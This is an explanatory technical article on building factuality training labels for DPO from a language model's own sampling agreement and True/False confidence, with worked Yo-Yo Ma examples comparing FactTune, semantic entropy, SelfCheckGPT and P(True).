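# Using a Language Model's Own Confidence and Consistency to Label Responses for Factuality Training

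## What is a reference-free factuality label?

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The text is equally fluent whether or not it is true, and researchers call the false parts hallucinations. One way to reduce hallucinations is to train the model further on its own responses. A developer samples several responses to the same prompt, judges which is most truthful, and trains the model to make that response more likely. This judgment is called a factuality label.

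A reference-free factuality label comes from the model's own outputs or probabilities, without using any outside document. It can be based, for instance, on how often the model repeats an answer over many tries. A retrieval-verified label comes from a program that compares each statement in a response with retrieved documents, usually Wikipedia pages. A person can also label a response by looking up each statement. *Fine-Tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2024) proposed reference-free labels for training on long responses and tested them alongside retrieval-verified ones.

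### Two biographies of Yo-Yo Ma

Give a model the prompt "Write a short biography of Yo-Yo Ma" twice and it will usually write two different texts, because it picks each token partly at random. Suppose the two are these:

- Response A: "Yo-Yo Ma is a cellist. He was born in Paris in 1955 and graduated from Harvard."
- Response B: "Yo-Yo Ma is a cellist. He was born in Paris in 1953 and has three siblings."

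Response B is partly true and partly false. So is its second sentence, which gives the right city but the wrong year. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) found this mixing in 40% of the sentences in biographies that ChatGPT wrote at the time. The paper therefore splits a response into atomic claims, short statements that each contain one piece of information. Response A contains four, all true: Ma is a cellist, he was born in Paris, he was born in 1955, and he graduated from Harvard. Response B also contains four, but two are false, since Ma was born in 1955 and has one sister.

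The FActScore of a response $y$ is the share of its claims that a chosen source supports:

$$f(y) = \frac{\text{number of claims in } y \text{ that the source supports}}{\text{number of claims in } y}$$

Response A scores 1.0 and response B scores 0.5. Min and colleagues score a whole model by averaging its scores over the prompts it answers. ChatGPT's biographies scored 58% in 2023.

The formula assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, that the source never contradicts itself, and that all claims matter equally, so a wrong number of siblings lowers the score as much as a wrong profession. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the measure, keeps all of these assumptions. A claim can also be true even if the source doesn't support it. Min and colleagues searched the whole web for 30 claims about little-known people that Wikipedia did not support, and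 found that 3 were true. The score measures factual precision (the share of stated claims that are correct) but not recall (the share of relevant true facts that are stated), so the one-line biography "Yo-Yo Ma is a cellist" scores a perfect 1.0.

### From label to training

Whatever method scores the claims, the response with the higher average score is labeled as preferred. The prompt, the two responses and this label form a preference pair. Tian and colleagues sampled ten biographies for each person, which allows 45 pairs per person, and dropped the pairs with equal scores. A preference pair records which response scored higher but not by how much, so a small difference counts as much as a large one.

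The pairs then go into direct preference optimization (DPO), a training method from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Before DPO, developers usually fitted a separate reward model to human preferences and then used reinforcement learning to make the language model score well on it, which meant sampling new text throughout training. DPO needs only a fixed set of pairs and one loss, a quantity that training pushes down:

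$$\text{loss} = -\operatorname*{average}_{\mathcal{D}} \; \log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_w) - g(y_l)\,]\big), \qquad \text{where } g(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

- $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of preference pairs over which the average runs.
- $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred response ("w" for winning) and $y_l$ the rejected one ("l" for losing).
- $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to response $y$ after prompt $x$; $\theta$ stands for the weights that training changes.
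- $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability under the reference model, a frozen copy from before DPO began.
- $g(y)$ is therefore the change that training has made to the probability of response $y$, on a logarithmic scale: positive if the probability has risen, negative if it has fallen.
- $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
- $\beta$ is a positive number that sets how strongly training holds the model near the frozen copy.

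The loss follows from the older method's goal of earning a high reward $r(x,y)$ without drifting far from the reference model. The model that best meets this goal gives each response the probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)/Z(x)$, where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives $r = \beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z(x)$. Rafailov and colleagues also assume that the chance of $y_w$ beating $y_l$ is $\sigma$ of the difference between their rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so the $Z$ terms cancel, leaving the expression inside the loss. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) derives the loss the same way.

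At the start, the model and its frozen copy are identical, so both logarithms are zero, $\sigma(0)$ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of response A while halving that of response B. The expression inside $\sigma$ rises to 0.14 and the loss falls to 0.63. Each update raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, and it has the largest effect on pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order.

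No term in the formula measures whether a response is true. If response B had been labeled the better one, the same calculation would have made "1953" more likely, so the method depends on the labels being right more often than not.

The labels are used only during training. Afterwards, the model gives one ordinary response to each prompt, and no scoring is needed. Hallucination detectors that resample answers have to do so for every query. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han et al., 2024) estimates that this takes five to ten times as much computation as simply answering.

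### The cost of checking

Checking facts by hand is slow and expensive. Tian and colleagues, citing the experience of Min and colleagues, report that a professional fact-checker takes about nine minutes per biography and that checking 505 biographies cost about $2,000. At those rates, checking their own training set of 2,880 biographies (ten for each of 288 people) would have taken about 430 hours and cost more than $11,000.

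Min and colleagues had already automated much of this. Their program retrieves Wikipedia passages and has a language model judge each claim against them. Its best versions estimated a model's overall FActScore to within two percentage points of the human figure. These estimates are averages over many biographies, so mistakes in opposite directions cancel out. Individual verdicts were less reliable, and because a preference label compares only two responses, their mistakes have less chance to cancel.

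Automated checking also needs a corpus of reference texts that a program can search, and Tian and colleagues point out that good ones are hard to find in niche domains. A reference-free label doesn't need a corpus, though producing one may require other outside help. For their reference-free labels, Tian and colleagues had GPT-3.5, a separate and stronger model from OpenAI, split the responses into claims and turn the claims into questions.

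### Calibration and AUROC

This approach assumes that a model is right more often when it is confident. Kossen and colleagues illustrate this with a model asked several times for the capital of France. It will produce Paris every time if it has learned the answer, but might otherwise produce different cities, such as Naples, Rome and Berlin.

Tian and colleagues justify the premise with calibration, the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. A model that gives 100 answers at 70% confidence is calibrated at that level if 70 of them are correct, and overconfident if only 50 are. For a calibrated model, the average confidence over many claims equals the share that are true, so confidence can replace the fact-checker.

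But a label has to separate better responses from worse ones, and calibration alone does not guarantee that. The usual measure of separation is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Suppose a model gives its three correct answers 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and its two wrong answers 0.7 and 0.3. The correct answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs (the exception is 0.6, which is below 0.7), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores give 0.5 on average.

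A model that assigns 70% confidence to every answer and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5. It is useless as a labeller because every biography scores 0.7, every pair ties, and no training data remain. A model with slightly more varied confidence is hardly better. If it assigns 65% to 100 answers and 75% to another 100, and exactly 65 and 75 are correct, respectively, it is again perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is only 0.56.

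A model can also be poorly calibrated and still separate correct answers from wrong ones. If it gave 99% to every correct answer and 98% to every wrong one, it would be very overconfident about its errors, but it would rank every correct answer above every wrong one, for an AUROC of 1.0. Separation matters more than calibration for these labels because a preference pair records only the order of two responses.

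Calibration and AUROC also do not always improve together in practice. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, call AUROC "indifferent to calibration" and found that putting more worked examples in the prompt mainly improved calibration and had less effect on AUROC. Good calibration is therefore weak evidence that a model will label well.

### Where the premise comes from

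Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic are usually cited for the idea that a model's confidence carries information about its own errors. Working with models of up to 52 billion parameters, they first showed that the larger ones were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions when the prompt included the lettered options. They then had the models evaluate their own free-form answers by prompting them with a question and a proposed answer and asking whether the answer was true. The probability the model assigned to "True" became known as P(True). The largest model's answers were correct far more often when P(True) was above 50% than they were overall. However, models tended to rate their own samples as plausible, and P(True) was mostly near 50% unless the prompt included worked examples.

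Self-judgement later became a source of training labels. In *Self-Alignment for Factuality*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2024) argued that a model may state a fact wrongly in one sample and correctly in another, and that it can sometimes recognise an error it has just written. They too found plain P(True) overconfident. A model can also deny knowing something it can answer correctly. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026), a model correctly named lignite as the brown, fibrous kind of coal, but replied that it did not know when the question began with "Do you know the answer?"

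Token-level certainty is the signal that requires the least computation, because the model already calculates token probabilities as it writes. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) explains the signal with two unfinished sentences. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model is likely to put most of its probability on "footballer". After "John Smith is a", the probability spreads over many professions, and whichever one the model picks is likely to be wrong.

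Their own method used agreement between samples instead. They had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people, drew 20 more samples for each, and checked whether those samples supported each sentence of the original. The scores for whole passages correlated with human factuality ratings at 0.78, against 0.57 for the average of GPT-3's own token probabilities. This was encouraging because a preference label requires something close to a whole-passage score. Min and colleagues got a weaker result on biographies by InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model. On a 0-to-100 score for spotting unsupported claims, a version of the resampling check reached 66 and a retrieval-based check reached 79. They suspected that the people in the earlier test were better known. If so, agreement is a poorer guide on subjects that seldom appear in the training data.

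Answers should count as agreeing when they mean the same thing, even if their wording differs. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) gives the example of a model that answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. Treating these as three different answers gives an entropy (a measure of spread that is zero when one answer has all the probability) of 0.94. Grouping the two Paris answers gives 0.33, which better reflects how little doubt there is. The paper calls the entropy over these grouped answers semantic entropy.

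*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) compared the signals on 30 combinations of tasks and models. The average AUROC was 0.790 for semantic entropy, 0.698 for P(True), and 0.691 for entropy computed from token probabilities without grouping answers by meaning. The models tested are now old: Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. P(True) appeared to improve with model size, so the ranking may not hold for current models.

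Farquhar and colleagues limit their claim to what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next. A model that had learned "1953" from faulty training data would give 1953 every time, and a label based on agreement would count that claim in favour of response B.

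## How does agreement across samples become a label?

Agreement is easy to count when the answer is a single year, but two biographies of the same person rarely match in wording or order and often cover different facts. Counting agreement between them requires breaking them into smaller pieces. Tian and colleagues turn each biography into a list of questions, have a model answer each question 20 times, and count how many answers match.

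### From a biography to 20 answers

The model first writes ten biographies of each person, sampled at temperature 1.0, which means it picks each token with the probability it calculated. GPT-3.5 then lists the atomic claims in each biography and rewrites each claim as a question it answers. For example, "Yo-Yo Ma was born in 1955" becomes "In what year was Yo-Yo Ma born?"

Measured confidence depends heavily on how the question is worded. If GPT-3.5 turned "Yo-Yo Ma plays the cello" into "What does Yo-Yo Ma play?", half of a model's sampled answers might be "cello" and the other half "basketball". Its confidence would look low even if it always answered "cello" to the clearer question "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?" To get clear questions like this, Tian and colleagues put worked examples about Hillary Clinton and LeBron James in the prompt, such as "James was born in Akron" paired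 with "In what city was LeBron James born?"

Llama-1-7B, a model from Meta with 7 billion parameters, then answers each question 20 times. A few example answers in the prompt keep its replies well formed. Finally, a program sorts the 20 answers into groups. In the simplest version, two answers go in the same group if they contain the same words, apart from common ones like "the" and "in". "Paris" and "in Paris" match, but "Paris" and "Paris, France" do not.

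### Maximum and expected confidence

Suppose the answers fall into $k$ groups that hold shares $p_1, \dots, p_k$ of the 20 samples. Tian and colleagues try two scores:

$$\text{maximum confidence} = \max_i \, p_i \qquad\qquad \text{expected confidence} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i^2$$

If 14 answers are 1955 and six are 1953, the shares are 0.7 and 0.3. Maximum confidence is 0.7, and expected confidence is 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58.

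Both scores estimate the chance of a correct answer and assume that the model is calibrated. One also assumes that the model always gives its most common answer, which is right with probability 0.7. The other, expected confidence, assumes that the model answers at random from its own distribution. It then gives 1955 in 70% of cases and is right in 70% of those, and gives 1953 in 30% of cases and is right in 30% of those, so its chance of being right is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. The model wrote the biographies by random sampling, so expected confidence better matches how the model produced the claims.

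Expected confidence cannot exceed maximum confidence, and the two can rank questions differently. If 20 samples split evenly between two answers, both scores are 0.5. If 11 samples agree and the other nine each give a different answer, maximum confidence rises to 0.55 while expected confidence drops to 0.325.

A biography's score is the average of its claims' scores. Tian and colleagues call the model they train on maximum-confidence labels FactTune-MC and the one they train on expected-confidence labels FactTune-EC.

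Each person's ten biographies form 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 preference pairs, so 288 people yield 288 × 45 = 12,960 pairs, minus any ties. The same paper's second dataset, of medical questions, covers 150 conditions, with six questions about each and six answers per question. Its 900 prompts yield up to 15 pairs each, or 13,500 in total. Tian and colleagues chose these numbers to keep the two datasets about the same size.

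The method needs a lot of sampling. Before factuality training, Llama-1's biographies contained about 20 claims each. At that rate, the 2,880 training biographies contain about 57,600 claims, and Llama-1 must write more than 1.1 million short answers to score them. The cost of calling GPT-3.5 also grows with the dataset. Chen, Thirukovalluru and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering*, left FactTune out of their comparisons partly because it would have required two million GPT-3.5 calls on their data.

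### A worked example

Take the two biographies of Yo-Yo Ma again: response A, which is entirely true, and response B, which wrongly has him born in 1953 with three siblings. Suppose the model's 20 answers to each question come out like this:

| Question | 20 sampled answers | Maximum confidence | Expected confidence | Appears in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What instrument does he play? | cello 20 | 1.00 | 1.00 | A and B |
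| In what city was he born? | Paris 16, New York 4 | 0.80 | 0.68 | A and B |
| In what year was he born? | 1955 14, 1953 6 | 0.70 | 0.58 | A and B |
| Where did he graduate? | Harvard 12, Juilliard 8 | 0.60 | 0.52 | A |
| How many siblings does he have? | one 7, two 6, three 5, none 2 | 0.35 | 0.285 | B |

With maximum confidence, response A averages (1.00 + 0.80 + 0.70 + 0.60) / 4 = 0.775 and response B averages (1.00 + 0.80 + 0.70 + 0.35) / 4 = 0.71. With expected confidence, the averages are 0.695 and 0.64. Response A scores higher with both measures, so the label is correct.

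It is correct, but only because response A mentions a university where response B mentions siblings. The question about the birth year adds 0.70 to both responses, even though only one has the right year.

### A score for the question, not for the claim

If the end of response B were changed to say that Ma graduated from Harvard, as response A does, both responses would score 0.775 and the pair would be dropped as a tie, even though B would still have the wrong birth year. If response A were then changed to mention Ma's one sister instead of Harvard, it would still contain no errors, but its score would fall to 0.71 and response B would be preferred.

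This happens because the score is calculated without using the claim once GPT-3.5 has turned it into a question. In their 2023 preprint, Tian and colleagues illustrate the method with a biography that says Ma was "born in 1951". If 18 of the 20 sampled answers are 1955, that false claim scores 0.9, the same as the true one would. Chen and colleagues write that FactTune "disregards the claims entirely".

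Yes-or-no questions are the worst case. One of the medical examples that Tian and colleagues give GPT-3.5 turns a claim about the signs of breast cancer into a question about whether they include a lump. If a response listed a false symptom and the model answered "no" all 20 times when asked about it, the false claim would get a perfect score. Farquhar and colleagues, who generated questions from claims in a similar way, told the model to avoid yes-or-no questions.

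The design does make sense for Tian and colleagues' goal, which was to get the model to write about things it is likely to get right. A calibrated model makes most of its mistakes on questions where its answers vary across samples, so biographies that stick to safer questions will contain fewer errors on average. The score predicts how many mistakes a typical biography answering the same questions would contain, but it is much less useful for judging whether a particular biography contains them. A pair of biographies therefore provides a usable signal when the two cover different facts, but almost none when they give different answers about the same facts.

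Tian and colleagues describe expected confidence inconsistently. When discussing their design tests, they call it "the confidence of the fact from the original response", which would be 0.3 for a response that gives 1953. But the formula in the same paragraph gives 0.58 whichever year the response contains, and so does their worked example.

The formula gives the average, over many responses, of the confidence that the prose describes. If the year in the response is itself a random draw from the model's distribution, the confidence in that year will be 0.7 in 70% of responses and 0.3 in the other 30%, for an average of 0.58. That average would be fine for estimating a model's overall accuracy, but a preference label is a judgment about two specific responses.

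### Scoring the claim itself

An alternative is to score each claim by the fraction of samples that agree with it. In the worked example, response A still scores 0.775, because each of its claims is the model's most common answer. In response B, the year 1953 now scores 0.30 and the claim of three siblings scores 0.25, so the average falls to 0.59. The gap between the two responses grows from about 0.06 to 0.19. The version of response B with both Harvard and the wrong year now scores 0.675, so it no longer ties with response A.

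The drawback of a claim-based score is that it penalizes a response that gets the fact right when the model's most common answer is wrong. A question-based score gives that response the same credit as one with the common answer, so it neither rewards nor penalizes the correct answer.

SelfCheckGPT, the resampling check by Manakul and colleagues, scores what the response actually contains. With $N$ resampled passages, the inconsistency score of sentence $i$ is

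$$S(i) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} x_i^n$$

where $x_i^n$ is 0 if a judge model finds that passage $n$ supports the sentence, 1 if it finds that it does not, and 0.5 if its reply is neither yes nor no. Averaging over the sentences gives a score for the whole passage, and lower is better. If 18 of 20 passages give 1955 and none give 1951, a sentence with 1951 gets the worst possible score of 1.0.

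With SelfCheckGPT, a true but rarely mentioned detail can look like an error, because a passage that never mentions siblings does not support a claim about siblings. Asking the model "How many siblings does Yo-Yo Ma have?" avoids this problem, since every sample is then relevant to the claim. A developer can combine the two methods by asking the question and counting only the answers that match the claim.

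Chen and colleagues build training labels from agreement across samples and remove GPT-3.5 from the process. They sample 30 responses to a prompt and treat each sentence as one claim. A small embedding model turns each sentence into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and a program uses these numbers to group similar sentences across the responses. A sentence in a group of two or more adds one point to its response's score, and a sentence on its own subtracts one. The highest-scoring response becomes the preferred one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one. Building the labels for one prompt takes 3.3 seconds, compared with 1,376 seconds when GPT-4 extracts and checks the claims.

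This method is fast but crude. A sentence can be half true, and two sentences that differ only in a birth year may well be similar enough to be grouped together. The score is also a total, not an average, so length can affect it. Preferred responses were slightly longer than rejected ones in the data from Llama-3-8B, but slightly shorter in the data from Phi-3-mini, a smaller Microsoft model whose sentences matched each other less often.

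### What the design tests found

Tian and colleagues compared versions of their label by training Llama-1-7B on each one and measuring the share of correct claims in its output after training. They tested the question-based procedure against one that doesn't need GPT-3.5. In the second procedure, a program finds the named entities in a biography (people, places and so on), and the model rewrites each entity 20 times where it appears in the text.

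| How the facts are extracted | Score | Biographies | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| As questions | Maximum confidence | 0.819 | 0.668 |
| As questions | Expected confidence | 0.790 | 0.641 |
| As entities | Maximum confidence | 0.742 | 0.605 |
| As entities | Expected confidence | 0.718 | 0.623 |

Question-based labels gave higher precision than entity-based labels in every comparison. With maximum confidence, however, the model trained on question-based labels wrote fewer correct claims per biography, 9.7 against 12.2.

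One likely reason for the higher precision is that an unfinished sentence is often more ambiguous than a question. "Yo-Yo Ma was born in" can continue with a city or a year, and disagreement between the two isn't evidence of what the model does or doesn't know. Farquhar and colleagues encountered the same problem when they considered regenerating whole sentences in place, because one sample would describe the person's family and the next their profession.

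The choice between maximum and expected confidence seems to matter less. Maximum confidence did better in three of the four comparisons on Llama-1. On Llama-2-7B, expected confidence did better, by 0.797 to 0.783 on biographies and by 0.710 to 0.706 on medical questions. These differences are small, and I wouldn't choose a score based on them.

In the preprint, Tian and colleagues also compared two ways to group the answers: simple word matching, and asking GPT-3.5 whether two answers mean the same thing. They used 12 samples per question instead of 20. Word matching did better in all four comparisons. With maximum confidence on biographies, the trained model reached 0.840 with word matching and 0.794 with GPT-3.5.

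They found this surprising, and their explanation is only half convincing. They suspect that word matching always underestimates entropy, while GPT-3.5 errs in both directions and so adds more noise to the ranking. But word matching seems to overestimate entropy, because splitting "Paris" and "Paris, France" into two groups makes the answers look more varied. Their argument would still hold if word matching raised every score equally, since the order wouldn't change. However, a year has few possible phrasings and a description of a symptom has many, so word matching inflates entropy most for questions with long answers.

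Judging agreement by meaning can also fail. Farquhar and colleagues describe a model that dated a television service's launch to "1998" in some samples and "1 October 1998" in others. Their grouping method treated these as different answers and flagged a correct response as a likely error.

### Whose confidence is it?

Llama-1-7B generated all of the confidence samples in these experiments, as well as the biographies and medical answers in the datasets, even for training Llama-2-7B and its chat version. The phrase "the model's own confidence" is therefore accurate only for the Llama-1 experiments. In the others, Llama-2 learned from Llama-1's text, ranked by Llama-1's confidence. If Llama-2 had learned a fact that Llama-1 had not, the label would still have marked that fact as uncertain.

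Confidence scores from a different model can be much less accurate than a model's own. When Manakul and colleagues scored GPT-3's passages with the token probabilities of the 30-billion-parameter Llama-1, the correlation with human ratings was only 0.22, compared with 0.57 for GPT-3's own probabilities. They attribute this to differences in writing style, which can lead another model to assign low probabilities even to ordinary words. Style should matter less for short factual answers, and Llama-1 and Llama-2 are closely related, so Tian and colleagues probably lost less accuracy by using Llama-1's samples for Llama-2. They report no comparison with labels from Llama-2's own samples.

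### Ranking whole responses

Semantic entropy uses the same groups of answers as the confidence scores but summarises them differently:

$$\text{semantic entropy} = -\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i \log p_i$$

Like the confidence scores, agreement across samples misses errors that a model repeats every time. Li, Dai and Li (2026), in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, found that Llama-3-8B repeated itself word for word on about 12% of the questions it got wrong in one dataset.

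The entropy is a single number for the whole question, so it can't rank two answers to that question. To rank two biographies, a developer has to split them into claims, compute the entropy for each claim's question and prefer the biography with the lower average. In the worked example, response A averages 0.45 and response B averages 0.60 (using natural logarithms), so response A again ranks higher. In their preprint, Tian and colleagues tried entropy as a training label, with mixed results. With word matching, it did worse than maximum confidence on biographies (0.810 against 0.840) but better on medical questions (0.711 against 0.673).

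Farquhar and colleagues make the score depend partly on the claim itself. For each claim in a biography, they generate six questions, sample three answers to each, and add the original claim to each set of three answers before computing the entropy. If all three answers to a question are 1955, the entropy is zero for a claim of 1955 and 0.56 for a claim of 1951.

The fix is incomplete because entropy depends only on the sizes of the groups. Suppose the three answers are 1955, 1955 and 1953, and the claim is 1955. Two of the three answers support the claim, but the groups again have sizes three and one, so the entropy is 0.56, the same as when all three answers contradict the claim.

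Farquhar and colleagues also had to treat refusals separately. GPT-4 often replied that the information was not available, and 20 identical refusals would count as perfect agreement, so they set the uncertainty to its maximum whenever more than half of the answers were refusals. Anyone who builds agreement labels with a chat model that often declines to answer needs a similar rule.

In *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation*, Chen, Aksitov and colleagues (2023) put all the sampled responses, usually eight, into one prompt and ask the model to pick the most consistent one. The method doesn't group or score the responses, and it works even when no two match. In one example, each response was a different list of names, and the model picked the list whose names appeared most often in the others.

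The method is designed for choosing an answer at the time of use, but it could also produce labels. The chosen response would be marked as preferred over each of the other seven, which would not be ranked against each other. On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that tests truthfulness, the responses that Google's PaLM 2-L picked were truthful 67.7% of the time, compared with 62.9% for a random pick. Shuffling the responses made little difference. Using 16 responses instead of eight lowered accuracy on school mathematics problems, perhaps because the model has trouble with long prompts and with counting.

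### How many samples are enough?

Small samples make a model look more certain than it is. An answer with a probability of 5% will be missing from 20 samples 36% of the time, and from five samples 77% of the time. With five samples, the largest group of matching answers always contains at least a fifth of the samples, even if the model's probability is spread over hundreds of answers.

In *Mind the Unseen Mass*, Pan, Guo and colleagues (2026) sampled 100 answers per question, counted the distinct meanings, and measured how far smaller samples fell short of that count. The average error was 4.18 meanings with five samples, 3.65 with ten and 1.54 with 50.

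A label only needs to rank responses correctly, and using few samples harms the ranking less than it harms the count of distinct meanings. When Pan and colleagues used that count to separate right answers from wrong ones, the average AUROC was 0.68 with five samples, 0.71 with eight and 0.70 with ten. Their improved estimator came closer to the true count at ten samples but separated the answers slightly worse than the plain count did. For whole passages, Manakul and colleagues found that cutting the samples from 20 to four lowered the correlation with human ratings only from 0.78 to 0.76.

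Random noise matters more when two responses have similar scores. Suppose the model's top answer has a true share of 0.7 on every question. With 20 samples, the estimate for one question has a standard error of about 0.10, and the average over 20 independent questions has a standard error of about 0.02. Two biographies whose true scores differ by 0.03 would be ranked in the wrong order about 18% of the time, or about 36% of the time with three samples per question.

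Noise can also separate biographies that should tie. If a program draws new samples for every claim in every biography, the same question about Ma's birth year might score 0.70 in one biography and 0.75 in another, and the second would rank higher only by chance.

Training on all 45 pairs per person includes many such closely scored pairs. Chen, Thirukovalluru and colleagues tested the effect of including closer pairs, using their own label, by training on the best five and worst five of 30 responses instead of only the single best and worst. Precision after training was lower in three of four comparisons.

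## How does a model's judgement of its own claims become a label?

Resampling measures how often a model writes a given answer. A developer can also show the model a finished claim and ask whether it is true. Zhang and colleagues built training labels from P(True), the probability that the model answers "True".

### From verdicts to preference pairs

Llama-1-7B or Llama-2-7B first writes 30 candidate biographies of each person. GPT-3.5 then splits each biography into atomic claims and turns each claim into a question, as in the method of Tian and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues checked this step by hand on ten biographies. Eight of the 208 claims were ambiguous. One was "Itakura started his professional career", which gives no date or club. All 208 questions were sound.

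The model then reads a prompt that contains a few worked examples, the question, the claim as a proposed answer, and two options, A for true and B for false. The prompt tells it to judge from its own knowledge. It doesn't have to write anything, because a program simply reads off the probability of "A" as the next token. A biography's score is the average over its $n$ claims:

$$\text{score}(y) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} P(\text{True} \mid q_i, c_i)$$

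where $c_i$ is a claim and $q_i$ is the question made from it.

This takes much less computation than resampling, though it still requires the calls to GPT-3.5. Llama-1-7B's biographies contained about 25 claims each in these experiments, so scoring 30 biographies takes about 740 readings. Sampling 20 answers per claim would take nearly 15,000 short generations.

The method ranks each person's 30 biographies by score and puts the top 30% in the preferred group for Llama-1-7B, the weaker model, and the top 50% for Llama-2-7B. Each preferred biography is paired with every rejected one, which gives 9 × 21 = 189 pairs per person for Llama-1 and 15 × 15 = 225 for Llama-2, minus any ties. Biographies in the same group are never paired, which excludes many pairs with similar scores, but the lowest-scoring preferred biography is still paired with the highest-scoring rejected one, however small the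 difference. With 50 people in the training set, there are at most 9,450 pairs for Llama-1 and 11,250 for Llama-2.

### The same two biographies

Suppose the model judges the claims about Yo-Yo Ma as follows. The maximum-confidence column repeats the shares from the sampling example.

| Claim | Maximum confidence | P(True) | Appears in |
|---|---|---|---|
| He is a cellist | 1.00 | 0.98 | A and B |
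| He was born in Paris | 0.80 | 0.90 | A and B |
| He was born in 1955 | 0.70 | 0.80 | A |
| He was born in 1953 | 0.70 | 0.35 | B |
| He graduated from Harvard | 0.60 | 0.72 | A |
| He has three siblings | 0.35 | 0.45 | B |
| He has one sister | 0.35 | 0.55 | neither |

Response A averages 0.85 and response B averages 0.67. Both methods score A higher, but the gap is 0.18 here and about 0.06 with maximum confidence. The birth year now affects the score because the prompt contains the claim itself, so the model can reject 1953 while accepting 1955.

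The two labels rank the responses differently in the altered pair where response A mentions Ma's one sister instead of Harvard, and response B ends with Harvard but still has the wrong year. Maximum confidence scores B higher, at 0.775 to A's 0.71. P(True) correctly ranks A higher, at 0.81 to B's 0.74.

P(True) can also mislabel a pair that sampling labels correctly. When a model answers a question 20 times, each extra answer of 1953 means one fewer answer of 1955. Separate True/False prompts let both dates score high, so a model that finds any specific detail plausible might give 0.80 to 1955 and 0.85 to 1953. If it also gave 0.80 to the three siblings, the original response B would average 0.88 and wrongly beat response A.

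### Why ask instead of resampling?

Zhang and colleagues argue that agreement across samples still depends on what the model generates, even when the model would rate a better answer as more likely to be true. Suppose 14 of 20 answers are 1953 and six are 1955, but the model gives the P(True) values in the table. Scoring each claim by its share of the samples favours 1953, which is wrong, while P(True) favours the correct year, 1955.

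Some evidence supports this. Kadavath and colleagues found that the advantage of answers rated above 50% grew with model size, and took this as a sign that judging improves faster than answering. *Inside-Out* (2025) found more direct evidence of unexpressed knowledge. In three models, a score computed from internal states ranked answers more accurately than any score based on outputs, with an average relative gap of 40%. This is good evidence that models hold facts they don't state, but not that a True/False question reveals them.

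Mi, Sheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Logical Consistency as a Bridge* that a model's verdict can be wrong in the same way as its answer, because the model generates both, and that models tend to favour their own text. Kadavath and colleagues had already seen part of this problem when they found that samples from smaller models were easier for models of every size to judge. They suggest that a model's own samples may lie close to its boundary between true and false, where judging is hardest.

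The objection seems right about untrained judges. In Zhang and colleagues' biography tests, training on P(True) labels from an untrained judge gave about the same factual precision as training on agreement labels. The P(True) labels had a clear advantage only after the team trained the judge.

### Why overconfidence changes the ranking

Zhang and colleagues trained the judge because plain P(True) was overconfident. Llama-2-7B's confidence on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, tended to be higher than the share of its verdicts that were correct.

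Inflating every score doesn't change how single short answers rank, but it can change how biographies rank, because a biography's label is an average of scores. Kadavath and colleagues found that a chat model trained on human feedback looked badly calibrated, and that using a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed this. For a True/False question, this means dividing the log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "True" to that of "False") by 2.5.

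If one biography has claims scored at 0.99 and 0.50, and another has claims at 0.80 and 0.75, their averages are 0.745 and 0.775, so the second ranks higher. After the correction, the first pair of scores becomes 0.86 and 0.50, and the second becomes 0.64 and 0.61. The averages are now 0.68 and 0.62, so the first biography ranks higher. AUROC is the same before and after because the four claims are still in the same order, so a good AUROC on single claims doesn't guarantee good labels for long responses.

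### Self-Knowledge Tuning

The remedy, Self-Knowledge Tuning, trains a copy of the model to judge its own answers. It has three steps:

1. The model answers each question 30 times.
2. A smaller language model, DeBERTa, compares each answer with the known correct one, called the gold answer. An answer counts as correct only if each of the two implies the other. If the gold answer is "Paris", then "France" fails, because being born in Paris implies being born in France but not the reverse.
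3. Each answer becomes a True/False example with a right verdict, $r_+$, and a wrong one, $r_-$. For a correct answer, $r_+$ is "A" and $r_-$ is "B". For an incorrect answer they are reversed.

Training then minimises

$$\text{loss} = -\operatorname*{average}_{(q,a,r_+,r_-)} \; \log \sigma\big(\log \pi_\phi(r_+ \mid q,a) - \log \pi_\phi(r_- \mid q,a)\big)$$

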